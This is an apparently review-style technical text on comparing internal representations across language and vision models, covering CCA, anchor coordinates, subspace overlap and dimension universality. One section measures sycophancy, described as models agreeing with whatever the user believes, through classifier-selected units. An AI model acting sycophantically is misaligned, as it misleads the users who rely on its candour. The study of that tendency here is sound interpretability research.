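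### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more flexible maps. It's easiest to compute from principal components:

1. Run PCA in each model and keep the first $k$ components.
2. Divide each component's scores by their standard deviation, so that they all have variance 1.
3. Compute the $k\times k$ table of correlations between the two models' scores.
4. Take its singular value decomposition. The singular values are the canonical correlations, and the singular vectors are the combinations of components that achieve them.

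Step 2 discards the variances, so CCA preserves which combinations of scores vary together but not the distances between items. It can therefore match PC1 in one model with PC20 in another.

This flexibility makes chance agreement a serious problem. For unrelated, normally distributed scores, the largest canonical correlation is approximately

$$r_{\max}\approx2\sqrt{c(1-c)},\qquad c=\frac{k}{n},$$

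as long as $k$ is at most half of $n$. With 200 questions, this gives about 0.44 if $k=10$, 0.87 if $k=50$ and 1 if $k=100$. Keeping it below 0.2 takes about 100 questions for every component kept.

Activations from two models can also correlate because both models processed the same text, and adding more items does not fix this. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained twelve small transformers from different seeds to predict a random sequence of four tokens. Random three-dimensional subspaces of each network's activations had average canonical correlations of 0.89, 0.65 and 0.16. The first two are presumably high because almost any subspace of the activations carries some information about the current token.

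The subspaces the networks used for their predictions differed clearly from random subspaces only in the third correlation, which was 0.95. In the three networks Schiffman examined most closely, these subspaces were 76 to 89 degrees apart in the original coordinates, about as far apart as unrelated subspaces. Their scores still matched almost perfectly.

### Coordinates defined by anchor inputs

Instead of fitting a map, a researcher can describe every activation by its similarity to a fixed set of inputs. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ran the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the anchors' mean activation $\mu$ and scaled each anchor's activation to length 1, which gives vectors $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{300}$. The anchor coordinates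 of an activation $h$ are its cosines with these vectors:

$$\pi(h)_i=\hat a_i\cdot\frac{h-\mu}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}.$$

For a direction $v$, such as a difference between two means, the formula uses $v$ without subtracting $\mu$. Each vector now has 300 coordinates, whatever the model's width. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these coordinates, because the anchors rotate too. The method preserves angles to the anchors and loses anything outside the space they span, which has at most 299 dimensions after centering.

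Kim and Han compared directions for ten properties, including refusal, sentiment and mathematics. Each direction is the mean activation for one set of prompts minus the mean for a contrasting set. Directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 in anchor coordinates among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others.

The number of anchors had little effect on classification accuracy. A classifier trained on four models' anchor coordinates was tested on the fifth model, Mistral, where it had to identify which of the ten properties a prompt represented. Its accuracy was 0.832 with 75 anchors and 0.843 with 600.

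Although there is no map to overfit, anchor coordinates can exaggerate similarity when one component dominates the anchors. Suppose PC1 has half of their variance and 250 other components share the rest equally. Let two directions each have a weight of 0.3 on PC1 and be otherwise at right angles. Their actual cosine is $0.3^2=0.09$, but their cosine in anchor coordinates is

$$\frac{0.09\times0.5}{0.09\times0.5+0.91\times0.002}\approx0.96.$$

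The average similarity between different properties' directions, such as refusal in Llama and mathematics in Qwen, would be a useful baseline, but Kim and Han don't report it. They also chose each model's layer to maximize the similarity they were measuring, which probably raises the 0.79 somewhat. The classifier's accuracy is better evidence, since it would be near 0.10 if the ten properties were indistinguishable.

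Gemma's low similarity may come partly from the choice of layers. Its ten-way accuracy was 0.16 with the selected layers, but an estimated 0.4 or so when every model used the layer five eighths of the way through. This estimate is inferred from the mean and spread over the five models, and it assumes that the other models still performed about equally well. Gemma's own layer was the same in both tests, so the improvement must come from the change in the other models' layers. Gemma also does not seem unusual in general, because Lu and colleagues found that its PC1 for roles agreed closely with those of Llama and Qwen.

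An intervention gives some evidence that matched directions have similar effects in different models. Kim and Han averaged the refusal directions of four models in anchor coordinates, converted the average into Mistral's coordinates and added it to Mistral's activations. Increasing the strength of the added direction from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 22% to 65%. The same increase raised the rate from 40% to 47% with a random direction and from 10% to 54% with Mistral's own refusal direction.

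### Checks on a fitted match

Aligning two models' components can itself create agreement, so a good fit on the items used for alignment is weak evidence that the components match. The basic safeguard is to fit the map on some items and measure agreement on others. Closely related items should stay on the same side of the split, since a map fitted on one version of a question may work on another version but not on unrelated questions.

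Shuffling the pairings gives a chance level here, as it does for CKA, but the researcher has to refit the map after every shuffle so that the shuffled runs reproduce the overfitting without any real match.

Neither check shows whether the matched direction matches better than a random one with the same variance. In Schiffman's four-token networks, random subspaces would pass both checks because they do carry matching information about the current token. To test a specific component, researchers should compare it with random directions that have the same variance. A uniformly random direction usually has far less variance than a leading component, so it is too easy a baseline. One way to get suitable directions is to draw many random combinations of the principal components and keep those whose variance is within a few percent of the tested component's.

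Schiffman combined the first two checks in a test on six language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, *Mary*. For each model, Schiffman fitted a linear rule for how activations at the repeated name determine those at the end of the sentence. To use one model's rule in another, Schiffman fitted alignment maps on half of 652 pairs of prompts and tested the transferred rule on the other half. It explained 60% of the change in activations at the end of the sentence when the repeated name changed. The second model's own rule explained 77%, and a rule transferred with shuffled alignment explained about 0%.

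### One direction for singular and plural

Schiffman also looked for a component that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. The prompts contain a subject and a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets", so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose the wrong verb. Schiffman measured the preference for a plural verb as the sum of the model's output scores for *are* and *were* minus the sum for *is* and *was*.

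The method favors directions that vary a lot and also affect this preference. If the preference rises at the same rate along a direction $w$ for every prompt, the selected direction is proportional to $Sw$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A high-variance direction is therefore not selected unless the verb depends on it.

Schiffman found that one direction was enough in every model, and tested it by keeping only the variation along that direction, removing that variation, or reversing it around its mean. The table gives the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher plural preference than one with a singular subject, so 0.5 is chance.

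| Model | Unedited | Only this direction | Direction removed | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

When the direction is removed, the models perform well below chance, presumably because they then follow the second noun. This would also explain why they do better than usual when only this direction remains. Reversing it during open-ended writing produced errors such as "all men is created equal". The errors also affected verbs that weren't used to select the direction, such as *has* and *have*.

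The prompts' scores along this direction have correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. These correlations are partly due to the mix of singular and plural prompts. If singular prompts average −2 and plural prompts average 2 in both of two models, and the scores vary independently around those averages with variance 1, the correlation is already $4/(4+1)=0.8$. Schiffman therefore removed the effects of whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural, and the correlations remained positive. The singular–plural difference thus doesn't explain all of the original correlation, although it could still explain most of it.

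In the same tests, only the selected direction was both sufficient and necessary for choosing the verb. Neither PC1 nor the direction defined by the output weights for the four verbs was an adequate substitute. The difference between the mean activations for plural and singular prompts is close to the selected direction, with an absolute cosine of 0.92. The six models therefore share a component that clearly affects their output but isn't PC1. In the four-token networks, however, the first three principal components and the selected subspace were almost identical, probably because those networks had nothing else to represent.

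### A shared core with model-specific remainders

The results are less clear for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* compares sycophancy in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize sycophantic answers from the model's feed-forward units and kept the 42 to 101 units most useful for this. They ran PCA on these units and aligned the leading components between models with CCA.

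They did this once with the units' activations and once with a measure of how much each unit contributes to its layer's output.

| Average over pairs of models | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| First canonical correlation | 0.938 | 0.974 |
| First canonical correlation, random units | 0.367 | 0.317 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| Mean, same family | 0.627 | 0.677 |
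| Mean, different families | 0.480 | 0.639 |

Most pairs of models share one direction almost completely, but their other directions match much less well. For activations, the later directions also depend more on the model family. The researchers describe this as a shared core with family-specific remainders, and the core is clearer in the units' contributions than in their activations.

The shared direction may, however, mostly reflect the sycophancy label. The classifiers selected units because they predict this label, and the classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.95 between models. Randomly chosen units were not selected to predict the label, so they are a weak control. Removing the label's contribution before running CCA, as Schiffman did for singular and plural, would show how much else the models share.

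This analysis applied PCA only to a few dozen units that a classifier had already selected. PC1 explains between 18% (in one Gemma model) and 86% (in two Qwen models) of the variance in those units. These shares don't apply to PC1 of the full activations, where a component related to sycophancy could rank anywhere. As with the verb component, a direction can agree strongly between models without being the leading component.

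### When components change places

Two models can share components even when their PC1s disagree. Suppose both models represent topic and difficulty as uncorrelated signals. In model A, topic has variance 9 and difficulty has variance 4, and in model B the variances are swapped. PC1 is then topic in A and difficulty in B, so the PC1 scores have zero correlation, even though each model's PC1 perfectly matches the other's PC2. The gap between the eigenvalues is large in both models, so the difference in order is real rather than a near-tie that more questions might resolve.

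If components have only swapped order between models A and B, a researcher can match them by correlating each of the first $k$ components in A with each of the first $k$ in B and choosing the one-to-one pairing with the largest total absolute correlation. This search can also find chance matches, so it needs the same checks as a fitted map, using held-out items and shuffled pairings.

One-to-one pairing fails when one model's components are mixtures of the other's. Suppose topic and difficulty both have variance 1 in model B, but lie along directions 60 degrees apart. PC1 then follows their sum and explains 75% of the variance, while PC2 follows their difference. If model A's components are topic and difficulty, each of them correlates with each of B's components at an absolute value of 0.71, so the two possible pairings match equally well, and only moderately well.

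The two models nevertheless contain the same information in their first two components. Comparing the subspaces makes this visible. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the scores on component $i$ of one model and component $j$ of the other, the overlap of the first $k$ components is

$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_{ij}^2 .$$

The overlap equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/(n-1)$ for unrelated ones, or 0.025 for five components and 200 questions. In both examples, each squared correlation is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the overlap is 1. The overlap equals the average squared canonical correlation, but it needs no fitted map because the scores refer to the same items.

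*Rewriting or Reweighting?* applies the same overlap measure to axes within a single training history, where the coordinates remain comparable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap with the original subspaces for repetition and sycophancy was 0.745 after further training on example answers and 0.939 after training on preferences between answers.

The result depends on $k$, the number of components in the subspace. If the fifth and sixth components explain nearly equal variance, a five-component subspace can include a signal in one model and miss it in the other. The spectra may also have no clear gap at which to set the cutoff. For the sentences with two names, Schiffman found successive singular values only 1% to 8% apart in almost every case and had to set the cutoff by testing how the models behaved. Reporting the overlap for several values of $k$ shows whether the conclusion depends on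 the cutoff.

A high overlap between the models' subspaces shows that they share a group of leading components, but it doesn't show which of these reflects difficulty. To test this, a researcher can fit a direction to difficulty within one model's subspace, map it to the other model using a map fitted on the same questions, and check whether it ranks new questions by difficulty in the second model.

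## Which image dimensions recur across 162 vision models

Image networks allow a broader test of architecture than language models do, because researchers have published many designs trained on the same task. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 162 image networks to find which dimensions recur from one network to the next and whether architecture affects how many do. The set consists of 99 convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image; 51 transformers; nine MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention; and three hybrids.

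### From activations to 50 dimensions

Every network processed the same 22,248 photographs from the THINGS database, with 12 photographs for each of 1,854 kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues took each network's activations in the second-to-last layer and computed a similarity for every pair of images:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

$z_i$ is the activation for image $i$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The best $\sigma$ was usually 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between images. Two images at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.04 to 0.14, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 at a quarter of that distance. The similarities therefore mostly reflect which images are close neighbors. An image with an extreme activation has a similarity of almost 0 to ordinary images, so a few such images can't dominate the result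 as they can in PCA.

The next step was to approximate each network's similarity table with 50 dimensions:

$$\min_{W\ge0}\;\lVert S-WW^\top\rVert_F^2 .$$

Symmetric non-negative matrix factorization produces the matrix $W$, which has a row for each image and a column for each dimension. Its entries, called loadings, can't be negative. One dimension might have high loadings for pictures of food and zeros for all other images. Like PCA scores, loadings refer to the same images in every network, so they can be compared without an alignment map.

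### What non-negativity fixes and what it gives up

Without the non-negativity constraint, rotating $W$ by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ would fit equally well, because $(WQ)(WQ)^\top=WW^\top$. PCA chooses one solution by variance, but this doesn't work when eigenvalues are equal. Suppose half the images show animals and half show tools, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. PCA without centering then has two equal eigenvalues and could return any mixture of the two groups. The non-negative solution gives animals the loadings $(1,0)$ and tools $(0,1)$. Any rotation would make some loadings negative, so only the order of the dimensions is arbitrary.

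The constraint is less effective when few loadings are zero. If animals have loadings $(2,1)$ and tools $(1,2)$, both can rotate by up to 26 degrees in either direction without becoming negative. According to *Low-Rank Dependence Decomposition via Accelerated Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026), the solution is unique apart from the order of the dimensions if the loadings are "sufficiently scattered". For the general case, *Orthogonal symmetric non-negative matrix factorization under the stochastic block model* (2016) guarantees only that an exact solution is unique up to an orthogonal matrix.

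Mahner and colleagues ran the factorization five times per network from different random starts. The median agreement between runs was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Individual dimensions ranged from 0.23 to 0.995, so some depend heavily on the random start.

Non-negative factorization also loses some of the structure that PCA can represent. A principal component can place easy items at one end and hard items at the other, whereas non-negative factorization would probably split that scale into several dimensions, each covering part of the range. Its dimensions also have no built-in order, so none is equivalent to PC1. Mahner and colleagues add that the method can't recover features that encode concepts at several levels of abstraction.

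### The universality score

To compare two networks, the researchers paired their dimensions one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine. Because even unrelated dimensions have a positive cosine when no loading is negative, they shuffled the images 1,000 times, repeated the matching, and used the 95th percentile as the chance level. They then rescaled the scores as in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A dimension's universality is its average score over the other 161 networks.

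The 8,100 dimensions had scores from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.196. The highest score is 64% of the median agreement between repeated factorizations of the same network, which was 0.84. A score of 0.54 could mean a moderate match in every network or a nearly perfect match in just over half of them.

One-to-one matching also lowers the score when networks divide the same content differently. If one network has a single dimension for animals and another has separate, equally strong dimensions for mammals and birds, the best squared cosine is only 0.5.

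The ranking of networks by average universality doesn't depend much on which photographs are used. It correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in cluttered scenes.

### Recurring dimensions are easier to interpret but no more important

Mahner and colleagues asked 432 people to label 1,059 representative dimensions, each shown as a grid of its 64 highest-loading images. Raters chose whether the images shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and only 4% of the most universal. Among the most universal, 80% involved a concept, with or without a visual property.

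The labels are somewhat noisy because raters agreed with the majority only about two thirds of the time, but a test without raters gave a similar result. The better a taxonomy of word meanings predicted a dimension's loadings, the more universal the dimension tended to be, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was about 0 for simple image statistics such as color and contrast.

Unstable factorizations may explain part of this relationship. A dimension that changes between two runs on the same network is unlikely to recur in other networks, and raters may find it harder to interpret. Comparing only dimensions of similar stability would show how much of the relationship remains.

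A set of photographs with 1,854 kinds of object gives networks many opportunities to represent categories in similar ways. A set with fewer categories and more varied lighting might produce different universal dimensions.

The layer also affects which dimensions recur. A tenth of the way through the networks, average universality was 0.377, almost twice as high as in the second-to-last layer, but raters labeled only 3% of the dimensions at that depth purely conceptual. Even there, the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret.

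A dimension's universality is nearly unrelated to its importance. Mahner and colleagues measured importance by how much less of the similarity table the approximation explains when the dimension is removed. The correlation between importance and universality was 0.01 over all dimensions, with a median of 0.08 within a network. A dimension can therefore account for much of one network's similarity structure without recurring in others.

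### Architecture, training task and data

To test what determines universality, Mahner and colleagues averaged each network's universality over its 50 dimensions and compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one factor. In the table, $\omega^2$ estimates the share of variance between networks that the factor explains, and $g$ is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

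| Factor | Networks | Effect size | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained to classify ImageNet photographs | $\omega^2=0.07$ | 0.33 |
| Training task | 23 ResNet-50s from the Taskonomy project | $\omega^2=0.60$ | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 ResNet-50s | $g=1.76$ | 0.065 |
| Training with images, captions or both | 9 transformers | $\omega^2=0.38$ | 0.43 |
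| Larger or smaller version of ImageNet | 12 in matched families | $g=-0.18$ | above 0.99 |

Universality also had little relation to model size or performance. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.08, and its rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.04.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains universality. But training task had a large effect in the Taskonomy networks, where object and scene classification produced more universal dimensions than tasks such as removing noise. These networks all had low universality scores, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, so task may matter less in more typical networks.

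Several of the other tests are too small to rule out an effect. The p-values appear to include a correction for five tests. Without it, they would be about 0.07 for architecture and 0.01 for contrastive training. The 95% confidence interval for architecture extends to 29% of the variance.

Seven transformers had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different collections of web images and captions. Their universality varied less than that of seven randomly chosen networks. This suggests that the choice of collection matters little, but the variation would also be small if architecture or objective determined universality, because all seven share both. Narrower training data may have more effect. Among four networks of another design, one trained only on faces scored 0.056 and one trained on ImageNet scored 0.106.

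Similar averages for convolutional networks and transformers also don't show that the two groups share the same dimensions. Suppose a dimension occurs in all 99 convolutional networks and nowhere else. With perfect matches, it would score $98/161\approx0.61$. With matches at the typical ceiling of 0.84, it would score about 0.51, which is close to the highest score in the study even though the dimension depends entirely on architecture.

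Mahner and colleagues ran a better check by recomputing the scores without related designs. The new scores correlated at 0.83 with the originals, which is good evidence that universality doesn't come only from similar networks. However, they describe the excluded networks both as the same architecture class and as the same family, so it is unclear how much they excluded. If they excluded only a family, such as ResNets, dimensions specific to convolutional networks would have survived the test. Comparing the average match within architecture classes to the average match between them would test more directly whether universality depends on architecture.

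### Links to macaque and human data

If universal dimensions reflect the visual world rather than network design, they might also resemble biological vision. Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to predict activity at 298 recording sites in two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. The sites were in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. Networks with higher universality made better predictions (correlation 0.74).

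In about 4.6 million judgments, people chose which of three objects was least like the other two. Universality correlated at 0.76 with how often a network's choices matched people's. Within networks, the more universal half of the dimensions matched 42% of the judgments and the other half matched 37%. Random choices would match 33%.

Category structure explains only part of these links. After controlling for how consistently each network's dimensions group photographs of the same kind of object, the correlations were 0.76 for macaques and 0.58 for people. Including the Taskonomy networks, which learned narrow tasks and have low universality, would also strengthen both correlations if those networks predict biological data poorly.

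Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments. After that training, universality increased in eight of them, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258.

### Chen and Bonner's test with principal components

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) ran PCA on each layer's activations for 72,128 photographs. They then used ridge regression on another network's activations to predict each component's scores for 872 other photographs. A component's universality is the median, across the other networks, of the correlation between its predicted and actual scores. Because regression can recombine the other network's activations, a rotation between networks doesn't lower universality much.

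The analysis covered three sets of models: 20 copies of ResNet-18 with different seeds, 19 architectures trained on the same task, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. In each set, most components scored near 0 for universality and a few scored near 1. Highly universal components therefore do not require a shared architecture.

Both studies found dimensions that recur across different designs, and in the later layers these dimensions tend to group images by meaning. Both also link universality to biological vision. In Chen and Bonner's study, a component's universality correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 with how well human brain scans predicted it. The correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after controlling for the component's rank by variance. The studies aren't fully independent, because Michael Bonner is an author of both.

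Chen and Bonner found that leading components usually have high universality, while Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between universality and importance. Much of this apparent disagreement probably comes from the range of dimensions each study kept. Chen and Bonner kept every component, including thousands with very little variance that are unlikely to recur, whereas Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per network.

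Chen and Bonner also found that scores varied widely among the leading components, with some of the top ten scoring as low as components much further down. They warn against assuming that every leading component is universal. The large ResNets studied by Nguyen and colleagues are an extreme example: PC1 explained most of the variance but singled out different images in each seed.

### Untrained networks

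Mahner and colleagues report that untrained networks averaged 0.047 on their measure, close to the 0.030 for random noise and well below the 0.196 for trained networks. This seems to conflict with Usama and Chang's result that untrained language models had a higher CKA than trained ones.

Much of the conflict arises because the scores come from different comparisons. The score of 0.047 measures how well untrained image networks match trained ones, while Usama and Chang compared untrained models with each other. When Mahner and colleagues compared untrained versions of 79 architectures with each other, the average score was 0.223, slightly higher than for the trained networks. Both studies therefore found that untrained networks match each other better than trained ones do, although the gap is much smaller for images.

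The difference in measures could explain the smaller gap. Unlike ordinary CKA, the universality score corrects for chance, depends mainly on close neighbors and counts all 50 dimensions equally. The choice of measure can even reverse the order, as it did for the two language models that Cárdenas Piepereit compared.

The type of input probably matters too. Random filters preserve much of a photograph's brightness and color, so untrained image networks can agree about these properties. Chen and Bonner found that the universal components of untrained networks emphasize broad brightness gradients and have almost no relation to the meaning of image captions. In untrained language models, the agreement probably comes more from shared wording.

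The trained image networks learned different tasks from different data, which may reduce their agreement, while the untrained ones differ only in architecture and random weights. Comparing the same 79 architectures before and after training on one task would be a fairer test of how training affects agreement.

Untrained networks share dimensions with each other, but the low score between untrained and trained networks indicates that these mostly differ from the dimensions trained networks share. The similarity among trained networks is therefore not simply left over from before training, though architecture may still influence what networks learn. Measuring similarity between trained and untrained language models, with a correction for chance, would show whether the same is true of them.
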